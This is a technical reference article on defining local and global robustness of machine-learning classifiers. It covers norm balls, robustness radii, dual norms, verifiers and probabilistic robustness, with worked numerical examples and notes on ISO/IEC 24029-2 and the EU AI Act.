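# Local and global robustness of machine-learning models: definitions, and the limits of norm balls

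## The parts of a robustness claim

In machine learning, a trained model is robust if its output stays right, or at least stays the same, while its input changes. Researchers care about robustness because models that do well in testing often fail in use. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes several such failures. In training, one model diagnosed diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists, but it then could not grade many of the images that clinics in Thailand took in poor light. A coloured patch in the scene disabled another system, which self-driving cars use to track motion. An engineer would probably blame both failures on a lack of robustness, although bad lighting and a deliberately placed patch have little in common. Textbooks give little help in defining the term, and Freiesleben and Grote did not find it in the indexes of three of the field's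 most influential ones.

### Inputs, classes and distances

A classifier is a trained model that assigns each input one class from a fixed list. Its input is a vector x, an ordered list of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a vector of 784 numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The classifier computes a score for every class, and its prediction f(x) is usually the class with the highest score. If a photograph gets 0.7 for "car", 0.2 for "truck" and 0.1 for "airplane", the predicted class is "car". If fog changes the scores to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the prediction is still "car", but its lead over "truck" has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.05. Most researchers who define robustness for classifiers judge it by the predicted class rather than the scores, so they would say the model withstood the fog.

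To measure how much an input has changed, researchers compute a distance between x and the changed version x′. The usual distances all start from the differences between the two vectors, coordinate by coordinate:

- l-0 counts the coordinates that differ at all.
- l-1 adds up the sizes of the differences.
- l-2 squares the differences, adds the squares and takes the square root, which gives ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance.
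- l-infinity keeps only the largest difference.

(For p of 1 or more, the general formula is (Σ|xᵢ − x′ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and l-infinity is what this approaches as p grows. Strictly speaking l-0 is not a norm, because doubling every difference leaves the count where it was.)

Take an "image" of four pixels, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4), and change it in two ways:

| Changed version | What changed | l-0 | l-1 | l-2 | l-infinity |
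|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.4) | two pixels, by 0.1 and 0.2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 0.5) | all four pixels, by 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.1 |

The version with two altered pixels is closer to the original under l-0 and l-1, while the evenly brightened version is closer under l-2 and l-infinity. The distances differ much more in large images, so a distance means very little unless the norm is known. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a vector of 150,528 numbers. Raising each number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, gives an l-infinity distance of about 0.004, an l-2 distance of about 1.5 and an l-1 distance of about 590.

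The perturbation set S(x) contains the changed versions of x that the model has to withstand. The most common choice is a norm ball, which contains every input within some radius ε of x:

S(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }

In the four-pixel example, an l-infinity ball of radius 0.15 contains the evenly brightened version but not the one with two altered pixels. An l-1 ball of radius 0.35 does the opposite. A perturbation set doesn't have to be a ball; it can also be, for example, all rotations of a photograph by up to 5 degrees. An adversarial example is a member of S(x) on which the model's output changes or is wrong.

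The data distribution describes how likely different inputs, and their correct answers, are to occur. Developers cannot observe it directly, so they work from a finite sample, training the model on part of it and holding out another part as a test sample. The model's accuracy is the share of the test sample it gets right. This is a good estimate of accuracy in use only if the inputs in use come from the same distribution. Often they do not, which is called distribution shift. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) give the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine that presents images slightly differently.

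### How the norm ball became the default

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for people to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image. They searched for such changes by minimizing the l-2 distance between the original and altered images. The next year Ian Goodfellow and colleagues described a much faster method that shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount, each in the direction that raises the model's error, so the change has a fixed l-infinity size. The problem was also practical because adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, so an attacker may only need to be able to query the target model.

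The norm ball suited this research for two reasons. A small enough ε seems to ensure that people cannot tell x′ from x, so both have the same correct class and nobody has to label x′. A program can also compute, limit and minimise distance. These are good reasons to use norm balls in experiments on tiny changes, but much weaker reasons to define robustness by them, and attackers never had to stay inside the ball. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) describes how researchers began with imperceptible noise and later turned to visible changes, such as sunglasses on a face that a detector is supposed to find.

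### Definitions in standards and in law

Official definitions are looser and much broader. The main technical standard on proving robustness is ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). Its introduction describes robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under varying conditions". According to the standard, statistics can demonstrate this ability, but proving it requires some kind of formal analysis.

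That wording leaves open both the measure of performance and the conditions. For a proof, someone has to fill them in, and the standard shows how with a photograph that a network labels "car": does the network output a different label if the value of any one pixel changes? For a given network and a given image, the answer is a plain yes or no. (In the vocabulary above, S(x) is here an l-0 ball of radius 1.)

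Clause 5.1 of the standard divides robustness properties into local and global ones. A local property concerns one sample input from the test data. If the network correctly classifies an image as a car, the property might be that it also assigns "car" to every version of that image rotated by up to 5 degrees. As ISO/IEC acknowledge, this guarantee covers only that one image. A global property holds for all possible inputs. Global properties are easier to specify when each input feature has a meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, because a developer can then say which values are valid. A single pixel has no meaning of its own, and few people could say which combinations of brightness values in a 784-pixel image deserve a guarantee. Partly for this reason, engineers verify local properties more often.

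A very common kind of result falls between these two descriptions. A researcher tests 10,000 images and reports that the model withstood every allowed change on, say, 62% of them. This result covers many inputs, but only a small fraction of all possible ones. Confusingly, some authors also call it global robustness.

The European Union's AI Act uses "robustness" in yet another way. Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that decide on university admissions or assess creditworthiness. It requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life (European Commission, *Article 15*). Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. Adversarial examples appear only in paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, alongside attacks that tamper with training data.

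The Act does not define robustness. Nolte and colleagues read the legal term as matching what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, i.e. steady performance under noise and distribution shift, and they place robustness to adversarial examples closer to cybersecurity. The distinction depends on whether someone causes the disturbance intentionally. Lawmakers did not apply it consistently. A recital (a non-binding explanatory passage) still lists resistance to manipulation under "technical robustness", probably a leftover from the 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds. The distinction also fits the mathematics poorly, because a proof that no member of S(x) changes the predicted class applies to every input in S(x), whether an attacker chose it or random sensor noise produced it.

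Article 15 does not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the article's application without changing its wording. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards, which would have to provide a workable definition of robustness, were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards are ready, so providers could conceivably have to meet the robustness requirement before anyone has specified what their systems must be robust to. The regulation also lets systems that meet certain conditions under a separate EU law on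 the cybersecurity of digital products count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, so some providers may end up dealing with adversarial examples under that law instead.

### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

Freiesleben and Grote offer a way to sort this out. In everyday speech a coffee machine is simply robust, full stop. They argue that for machine learning this is too little, and that a robustness claim has four places to fill. The *target* is whatever should stay stable, the *modifier* is whatever changes, the *domain* is the range of changes that count, and the *tolerance* is how far the target may move. The target is robust to the modifier if no intervention on the modifier within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols, with D for the domain and τ for the tolerance:

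d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ τ  for every m in D

T is the target as it stands, and d measures the distance between two of its values. The notation do(M = m), from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that someone sets the modifier M to m rather than just observing that value.

Their running example is a model that detects COVID-19 in X-ray images. Suppose the target is accuracy, the modifier is the scanner, the domain is three scanners other than the hospital's own, and the tolerance is 3 percentage points. If accuracy is 94% on images from the hospital's scanner and 93%, 92% and 89% on the other three, the drops are 1, 2 and 5 points. The model is not robust, because the 5-point drop exceeds the tolerance. The average drop, about 2.7 points, is within the tolerance, but the definition requires this "for every m in D", not on average. The same model with the same results would be robust if the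 domain excluded the worst scanner or the tolerance were 5 points.

Freiesleben and Grote's definition is intentionally strict. Every scenario in the domain counts equally, so one outlier is enough to make a robustness claim false. They contrast this with uncertainty estimates, which give likely scenarios more weight. The right tolerance depends on the use, and they would allow much less for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

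Ben Braiek and Khomh adopt the analysis for machine-learning models but state the tolerance as a minimum level of performance instead of a permitted change. The two conditions are not equivalent, since a model whose performance drops from 99% to 91% meets a minimum of 90% but exceeds a permitted change of 5 points.

One objection to the causal reading is that a classifier is a mathematical function, and evaluating it at x′ after evaluating it at x involves nothing causal. Freiesleben and Grote grant that a causal description of a purely functional relationship means "taking a sledgehammer to crack a nut", but reply that real models run on physical machines and that many of the relevant dependencies are causal. The objection seems right for a single input that someone alters by hand, where do(X = x′) just means computing f(x′). The causal reading is more useful for distribution shift, because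 replacing a scanner changes the images and may also change which patients get a scan.

The formula also compares the target only with itself, so a useless classifier that assigns "car" to every image passes any test whose target is the predicted class. Freiesleben and Grote accept this and hold that robustness is only worth analyzing in a model that already performs well on ordinary test data. Other researchers' definitions require the model to be right at x as well as stable around it.

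"The model is robust" leaves all four places empty. ISO/IEC's rotation example fills every one of them: the predicted class of one car photograph, the angle of the photograph, up to 5 degrees either way, and no change at all. The main notions of robustness fill them like this:

| Notion | Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | predicted class at one given x | that input | S(x) | zero |
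| Global | predicted class at every possible input | any input | S(x) around every possible x | zero, unless the definition allows exceptions |
| Sample | share of test inputs on which the model is right | the test inputs, each on its own | S(x) for every x in the test sample | a permitted drop in that share |
| Shift | accuracy in use | the distribution that inputs come from | a stated set of distributions | a permitted drop in accuracy |

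The table can be filled in other ways. Freiesleben and Grote treat adversarial attacks as a kind of distribution shift in which the environment works against the model, so their target is performance in use, not the class assigned to one image. Whether a single mathematical definition can cover both attacks and other shifts is a separate question. A result for one row of the table does not carry over to another without further argument. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that a robustness guarantee may depend on a threat model (an assumption about what an attacker can change) that natural shift does not imply.

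The "global" row is consistent with Freiesleben and Grote's objection to universal domains. They think such domains generally make little sense because, for any model, there is some distribution on which its performance drops. That objection concerns accuracy under arbitrary distributions. A global property in ISO/IEC's sense can still restrict how far each input may move, and a model can satisfy it while being wrong about many inputs.

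A researcher does not have to fix all four parts of a robustness claim in advance. ISO/IEC allow a stability property to be closed ("is the variation under this threshold?") or open-ended ("what is the largest stable domain?"). In the open-ended form, the researcher fixes the target, the modifier and the tolerance, and measures the domain. For a single image and a chosen norm, the result is the robustness radius, which is the distance from the image to the nearest input that the model classifies differently.

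## Local robustness at a single input

A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, for a given norm and radius ε, if

f(x′) = f(x)  for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

If the perturbation set S(x) is not a ball, the condition "for every x′ in S(x)" replaces the condition on the distance.

This is a worst-case claim because it must hold for every x′, so it fails even if the only exception is not a possible input. If a pixel has brightness 0.02 and ε is 0.1 in l-infinity, the ball includes images where that pixel's brightness is −0.08. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) therefore distinguish the plain definition from two narrower ones. One covers only inputs that satisfy a stated constraint, such as brightness between 0 and 1, and the other covers only inputs that follow a given distribution.

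The distance condition sets how much change the model has to withstand. With ε = 0 the ball contains only x, so every classifier is robust at x. A classifier that is robust at some ε is also robust at every smaller ε, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one.

The equation f(x′) = f(x) compares two of the model's own predictions. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if the model is confidently wrong about x, such a guarantee only shows that the model stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

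### The robustness radius

Robustness at one ε implies robustness at every smaller ε, so each input x has a single threshold, the robustness radius r(x). The model is locally robust at x for every ε below r(x) and for none above it. Whether it is robust at exactly r(x) depends on which class it assigns to points on the decision boundary. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call r(x) the maximal safe radius.

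Inputs that a model classifies correctly can have very different radii. Izza and Marques-Silva trained a classifier with one input feature on five points, with 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0 and 0.7 and 1.0 in class 1. The trained model switches class at about 0.695 and classifies all five points correctly. The radius is about 0.305 at 1.0 but only about 0.005 at 0.7.

A single radius also doesn't show whether a model tolerates larger changes in some directions than in others. Li, Ji and colleagues, in *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that takes inputs between 0 and 1 and switches class at 0.5. At x = 0.3 the radius is 0.2, because an increase of just over 0.2 changes the class. But x can decrease by 0.3, all the way to 0, without changing the class. They propose separate limits for increases and decreases, which describe the safe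 region better but are harder to compare between inputs.

### A linear example and the dual norm

The radius for a linear classifier can be computed by hand. For example, a classifier with two input coordinates, weights w = (3, 4) and constant b = −5 has the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. It assigns class A if the score is positive and class B if negative. At x = (3, 1) the score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, so the class is A.

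To change the class, someone has to bring the score down by 8. A change δ = (δ₁, δ₂) alters the score by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, and the norm determines how much damage a change of size ε can do:

- Under l-infinity, both coordinates can move by the full ε. Lowering both reduces the score by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε, so the radius is 8/7, or about 1.14. The nearest boundary point is about (1.86, −0.14).
- Under l-1, the coordinates share one budget. The most damaging choice is to spend all of it on x₂, which has the larger weight. The score falls by 4ε, so the radius is 8/4 = 2, and the nearest boundary point is (3, −1).
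- Under l-2, the most damaging direction is straight against w. The score falls by 5ε, so the radius is 8/5 = 1.6, and the nearest boundary point is (2.04, −0.28).

The divisors 7, 4 and 5 are themselves norms of w, namely its l-1, l-infinity and l-2 norms. The general rule comes from Hölder's inequality:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p  whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1

For any w, some δ of each size makes the two sides equal, as the three changes above do. The largest possible fall in the score within the ball is therefore exactly ε‖w‖_q, and the radius is

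r(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q

The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. The l-2 norm is its own dual, and the l-1 and l-infinity norms are duals of each other. Under the rule, doubling w and b doubles every score but leaves every radius unchanged, so a high score is not a measure of robustness.

In large inputs, tiny changes add up. Consider a linear classifier for images of 784 pixels in which every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and an image with a score of 0.5. Changing one pixel by 0.064 moves the score by only 0.00064. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.064, each in the harmful direction, moves it by just over 0.5 and changes the class. (The l-1 norm of the weights is 7.84, and 0.5/7.84 is about 0.064.)

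With more than two classes, each competing class has its own boundary with the predicted class, and the radius is the distance to the nearest one. The nearest boundary need not belong to the class with the second-highest score. If class B scores 1 point below the predicted class and the difference between their weight vectors has dual norm 2, its boundary is 0.5 away. If class C scores 2 points below and the corresponding norm is 10, its boundary is 0.2 away.

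The rule is also useful for neural networks, although they are not linear. Many verifiers (programs that try to prove robustness) first find linear functions that lie below and above the network's scores everywhere in the ball. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the next step, which is to subtract ε times the dual norm of the lower function's coefficients from that function's value at x. This is done for the predicted class's lead over each other class, and if every result is positive, the prediction cannot change within the ball.

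Brau and colleagues describe a method that needs less computation for networks with a known Lipschitz constant L, which means that the scores never move more than L times as far as the input. For l-2 distances, the prediction cannot change within a distance of m/(√2·L), where m is the lead of the highest score over the second. With L = 1, a lead of 0.5 guarantees a radius of at least 0.35. The true radius may be much larger, because L reflects the steepest change in the scores anywhere, and the scores may change much more slowly around x.

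### Right, or merely unchanged?

Researchers use the name "local robustness" for at least three conditions. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, separate them by what the prediction at x′ has to match. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, analyse two of the three under names of their own. With c(x) for the true class of x, the conditions are:

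| Required of every x′ in the ball | Diochnos and colleagues' name for a failure | Gourdeau and colleagues' name |
|---|---|---|
| f(x′) = f(x), the model's prediction at x | prediction change | (none) |
| f(x′) = c(x), the true class of x | corrupted instance | constant in the ball |
| f(x′) = c(x′), the true class of x′ | error region | exact in the ball |

The second condition is equivalent to the first plus a correct prediction at x, because the ball contains x. The third also requires a correct prediction at x, but if the true class changes somewhere in the ball, the prediction has to change with it. All three are equivalent whenever the model is right at x and the true class is the same throughout the ball.

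Local robustness and correctness do not imply each other. For example, suppose the true class is "high" for inputs of 0.50 or more and "low" otherwise, and the perturbation radius ε is 0.04. One model switches from "low" to "high" at 0.60, and a second, perfect model switches at 0.50.

| Model switches at | x | Same as f(x) | Same as c(x) | Same as c(x′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | yes | yes | yes |
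| 0.60 | 0.55 | yes | no | no |
| 0.60 | 0.48 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | no | no | yes |

At 0.55 the first model is consistently wrong. At 0.48 it is right, but it still predicts "low" when the input rises to 0.51 and the true class becomes "high". In the last row the perfect model fails the first two conditions because its prediction changes when the true class does.

Gourdeau and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which inputs are strings of bits and the true class depends on whether the number of ones is even or odd. Flipping any bit changes the true class, so a perfect classifier violates the second condition at every input if the ball allows even one flip.

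The opposite error, making a model look far too robust, appears in Diochnos and colleagues' analysis of rules that output "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule depends on 5 bits, and the learned rule uses those 5 plus 95 irrelevant ones. By their formulas, changing the learned rule's prediction on a random string takes 50 bit flips on average, but making the prediction wrong takes at most 6. Setting the 5 relevant bits to 1 makes the correct answer "yes", while the learned rule almost always still outputs "no".

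Both papers favor the third condition for this reason. But checking it requires the true class of every x′ in the ball, which nobody has for photographs. The second needs only the label of x, which comes with any test set. The first needs no label, so it is the only one that a system in use could check on a new input. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) also argues for comparing the model with its own output, because a condition that uses the label mixes accuracy with robustness.

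Diochnos and colleagues reply, in effect, that a term should not be defined by what is easy to compute. They are right about the concept, and the first two conditions are best seen as proxies that work while the ball is small enough for the true class to stay constant. The section on norm balls covers whether the balls used in practice are that small. In this reference, "local robustness" means the first condition, and a correct prediction at x is a separate requirement.

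Recent papers still differ in which condition they use. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses the first, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses the second. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use both, defining local robustness relative to the label and the maximal safe radius relative to the model's own prediction. Under these definitions, a misclassified image is not robust at any ε but can still have a large safe radius.

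### Definitions that limit the change in scores

Another family of definitions replaces the class with the scores. Casadio and colleagues compare several, writing F(x) for the vector of scores:

- *Standard robustness* limits the change to a fixed tolerance τ: ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ τ for every x′ in the ball.
- *Lipschitz robustness* limits it in proportion to the change in the input: ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖.
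- *Strong classification robustness* requires the score of the true class to stay above some value η, such as 0.52.

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with τ = Lε, but the converse is false, because standard robustness allows the scores to jump by the full τ after a tiny change in the input. Strong classification robustness implies an unchanged, correct class only if the scores are probabilities and η is at least 0.5. With three or more classes, the true class could score 0.40 and lose to another class that scores 0.45.

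A change in a model's output can satisfy a limit on scores but violate a limit on classes, or the reverse. If two scores go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the class changes even though the scores have hardly moved. A much larger change, from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.60 and 0.40, leaves the class the same.

The same network can count as robust at very different shares of test images, depending on the definition. Casadio and colleagues trained small networks on images of clothing and used a verifier called Marabou to count the test images at which each definition held. One network, trained to satisfy the Lipschitz condition, met standard robustness at 100% of the images, kept the correct class at 34% and met Lipschitz robustness at none. Another, trained for standard robustness, met it at 65.8% but kept the correct class at only 2%.

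Score-based definitions make most sense when a model has no classes. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) examines neural-network controllers that output numbers to steer a gliding drone. It uses a form of standard robustness around each training point and looks for the strictest limit that each network can meet.

### What attacks and verifiers establish

The radius of a neural network is rarely known exactly. Researchers enclose it between two bounds, which come from different kinds of evidence.

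An attack is a search for an adversarial example. If it succeeds, the radius is at most the distance to the example found. In the linear example, an attacker who changes only x₂ might find (3, −1.1), which has a score of −0.4. This point is 2.1 away from x in l-2, so the radius is at most 2.1. The actual radius is 1.6, and the bound is higher because the attacker picked a poor direction. If the attack fails, we can conclude nothing about the radius, because the search may have missed an example. Brau and colleagues describe a pattern in which defences withstand known attacks until someone tries a stronger or just better-tuned one.

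A verifier can prove a lower bound on the radius. If it shows that no adversarial example exists within 1.2 of x, the radius is at least 1.2. Given enough time, a *complete* verifier either proves the property or produces a counterexample. An *incomplete* one may instead return "unknown", which is not evidence that the model is fragile. Incomplete verifiers are popular because complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero), and no known method is fast on all such networks. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* notes that hard cases often can't be solved with any reasonable amount of computation.

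Repeated queries to a verifier narrow the interval that contains the radius. If an attack has succeeded at 0.4, the next query could test 0.2, then 0.3 if the proof succeeds or 0.1 if it fails. Ten decisive answers shrink the interval from 0.4 to about 0.0004. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) speeds this up by reusing work between queries. If a verifier has shown that a combination of internal states is impossible in a large ball, that combination is also impossible in every smaller ball around the same input.

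For small networks, an optimization program can find the exact radius. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) computes the smallest l-infinity change that makes each competing class's score equal to the correct class's, then takes the minimum over the classes. Setting ε just below this minimum gives test cases that are known to be robust but hard to verify. These cases are useful because verifiers usually have to be judged on problems whose answers are unknown. The tests exposed a programming bug and several problems with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers.

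Scoring in the annual competition for these tools also allows for undecided cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. If two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must provide a valid counterexample, which the organizers can check by running the network on it.

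Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input has to satisfy the limits exactly. A tool still gets its points if the output meets the condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, but the counterexample then does not count against another tool's proof.

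*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that a proof about a network's exact mathematical function may not hold for the network that actually runs, because rounding makes its outputs depend on the precision and order of the computer's operations. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect and exploit these details, and the networks misled every verifier they tested. Such networks have to be built deliberately, so the problem matters most when the model's supplier is not trustworthy. For an ordinary network, the risk is probably confined to inputs very close to the decision boundary.

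Some methods estimate a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example without proving it. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, note that one such method's estimate was often higher than a known upper bound, which means attackers had already found adversarial examples inside the supposedly safe ball.

### Letting a small share of the ball fail

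Probabilistic robustness relaxes "for every x′" to "for nearly every x′". A model satisfies it at x if

P( f(x′) = f(x) ) ≥ 1 − α

where x′ is a random member of the ball and α is the largest share that may get another class. If α is 0.001, one member in a thousand may fail. The definition needs an extra ingredient, a distribution over the ball, and researchers often choose the uniform one.

Anyone who can run the model can estimate this probability by sampling. If 3,000 random points in the ball all keep the class, the share of the ball that fails is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, because a share of 0.1% or more would have produced at least one failure at least 95% of the time. The number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the image or the network, which is an advantage over formal proof. It grows as α shrinks, so a bound of one in a billion would take about three billion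 samples.

Webb and colleagues avoid this problem with multi-level splitting. They draw random inputs from the ball, keep those that come closest to changing class, make slightly altered copies of them and repeat. If they keep a tenth of the samples each round and reach a different class after nine rounds, the estimated share of the ball that changes class is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. Any failure found this way is an adversarial example. If none exists, the process would never end, so they stop once the estimate drops below a chosen threshold. The result is then a statistical estimate rather than a proof.

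The obvious objection is that an attacker searches for an x′ that fails rather than drawing one at random. The 784-pixel linear classifier has an l-infinity radius of 0.064, so an attacker can change its class at ε = 0.2, about three times that radius. If each pixel instead changes by a random amount between −0.2 and 0.2, the effects mostly cancel, and the chance of a different class is below one in 10¹⁷ (by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random terms). The model would therefore pass any practical sampling test at this ε. Casadio and colleagues found the same kind of gap in their networks. Random sampling gave a figure of 100% for standard robustness, while the verifier's figures for the clothing networks ranged from 0.5% to 100%.

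Defenders of the probabilistic definition mostly accept this and restrict the definition's use. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) introduces a version of it explicitly as a non-adversarial property. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Xingyu Zhao (2025) ties worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to reliability, where keeping the risk below an acceptable level is enough. Webb and colleagues add that a perfectly robust network for a self-driving car is almost certainly unattainable, yet the manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell. From a worst-case definition, the manufacturer would learn only that the network fails.

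This defence works only if the distribution resembles the disturbances that the model will meet, and the uniform distribution over a ball is an unrealistic model of noise. In an l-2 ball with 784 dimensions, 99.96% of the volume lies in the outermost 1% of the radius, so uniform sampling almost never tests a small change. Rain, blur and dirty lenses also don't alter pixels independently of one another. Instead of pixel noise, some estimators that Zhao surveys sample random rotations and shifts, which at least can happen to a real camera.

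## Global robustness over every possible input

A proof of local robustness covers one ball, but a model in use mostly meets inputs outside every ball that anyone has checked. The obvious remedy is to require local robustness everywhere at once:

f(x′) = f(x)  for all possible inputs x and x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

*Boosting the Robustness Verification of DNN by Identifying the Achilles's Heel* (2018) gives this definition and calls it "almost impossible" to meet, because most neural networks have adversarial examples. In fact, if inputs are real numbers that vary continuously, any classifier that meets the definition, neural network or not, must put every input in the same class.

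### Why no useful classifier meets the naive definition

Take two inputs a and b with different classes, and go from a to b in a straight line, in steps shorter than ε. If the class stayed the same on every step, b would have the same class as a. So the class changes on at least one step, and the two ends of that step are less than ε apart, which violates the definition. A smaller ε only means more steps. (Every point on the line has to be a possible input. If the set of possible inputs is connected but has an awkward shape, a chain of short steps inside it works just as well.)

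A variant of the argument finds a single input where the model is not robust for any ε. The midpoint of the line differs in class from at least one end, so the half between that end and the midpoint also has ends of different classes. Repeating this step shrinks the segment to a point z. Every ball around z, however small, contains inputs of two classes, so the robustness radius at z is 0. Izza and Marques-Silva prove both results and illustrate them with their one-feature classifier, which switches class at about 0.6946.

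The nearest training point, 0.7, has a radius of about 0.0054, so at ε = 0.005 the classifier is locally robust at all five training points. But the switching point has radius 0, because the classifier assigns it class 1 and assigns class 0 to every input below it. At ε = 0.005 the classifier is not locally robust at any input between about 0.6896 and 0.6996, a range that covers 1% of the interval from 0 to 1.

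### Inputs with gaps between them

Discrete inputs have a smallest step. An 8-bit image cannot change by less than 1/255 in l-infinity, so for any smaller ε the ball around an image contains only that image, and every classifier is trivially robust. At ε = 1/255 the proof works again, because repeated one-level changes in brightness can turn any image into any other. Izza and Marques-Silva make the same point about the l-0 distance, where the smallest step is one changed feature. They tested binarized neural networks at an l-0 distance of one and found counterexamples in every experiment.

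In general, a classifier meets the naive definition exactly when it assigns the same class to any two possible inputs connected by a chain of possible inputs, each at most ε from the next. A useful classifier can meet this condition if the possible inputs fall into groups more than ε apart. If no input between 0.4 and 0.7 can occur in the one-feature example, inputs of different classes are at least 0.3 apart, and the classifier is globally robust at every ε below 0.3.

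This works only if x′ must also be a possible input. If a faulty sensor can turn 0.7 into 0.69, the classifier is again robust only up to about 0.0054. Moving its switching point to 0.55, the middle of the gap, would raise this to 0.15, the highest value any classifier could achieve.

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes two verifiers that use categorical inputs to create gaps in the input space. They never compare inputs from different categories, so the predicted class may change between categories but not within one. That requirement is too strict for most classifiers, because their predictions also depend on continuous inputs.

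Gaps are little help for images because nobody can specify which images are possible, so most researchers have changed the condition on f instead. Their changes are incompatible in several ways, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed definition of global robustness.

### Limiting the change in scores

*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early verifier of the same name, includes a form of global robustness that applies to all inputs simultaneously. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, define it through the scores. With F_c(x) for the score of class c and D for a region of inputs, the condition is

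|F_c(x′) − F_c(x)| < τ  for every class c and all x, x′ in D with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The class has to change abruptly at a decision boundary, but the scores can change gradually, so a useful classifier can meet this condition. Katz and colleagues also wanted to avoid choosing a separate radius for each input, since an input deep inside a class should withstand large changes that one near the boundary can't. The score condition lets the same ε and τ apply to both.

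Like a local limit on scores, a global one still leaves open that the class may change. Izza and Marques-Silva therefore consider conditions on output values uninteresting for classifiers. That seems too harsh, because a bound on the scores protects some predictions. If no score moves by τ or more, the lead of the highest score over the second shrinks by less than 2τ, so any input with a lead of at least 2τ keeps its class. With τ = 0.05, an input with scores of 0.60 and 0.40 keeps its class, but one with scores of 0.53 and 0.47 might not.

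Verification is also much harder than in the local case. Neither x nor x′ is fixed, so Katz and colleagues give the verifier two copies of the network, one for each input, which doubles the number of ReLU units. In a small ball, many of these units behave linearly because their inputs stay on one side of zero. Fewer do over a large region, and each unit that doesn't can double the number of cases to check. Katz and colleagues concluded that, for now, researchers should apply the score condition locally, around chosen inputs.

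The definition is still in use, especially for controllers. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic conditions should not lead to drastically different control actions. Its verifier, SABRE, builds on earlier methods that track the difference between the two copies at every unit, which can give tighter bounds than treating each copy separately. For example, suppose a unit doubles its input, and x and x′ both lie between 0 and 1. Separate bounds allow the outputs to differ by up to 2, but if x and x′ are at most 0.01 apart, the outputs differ by at most 0.02.

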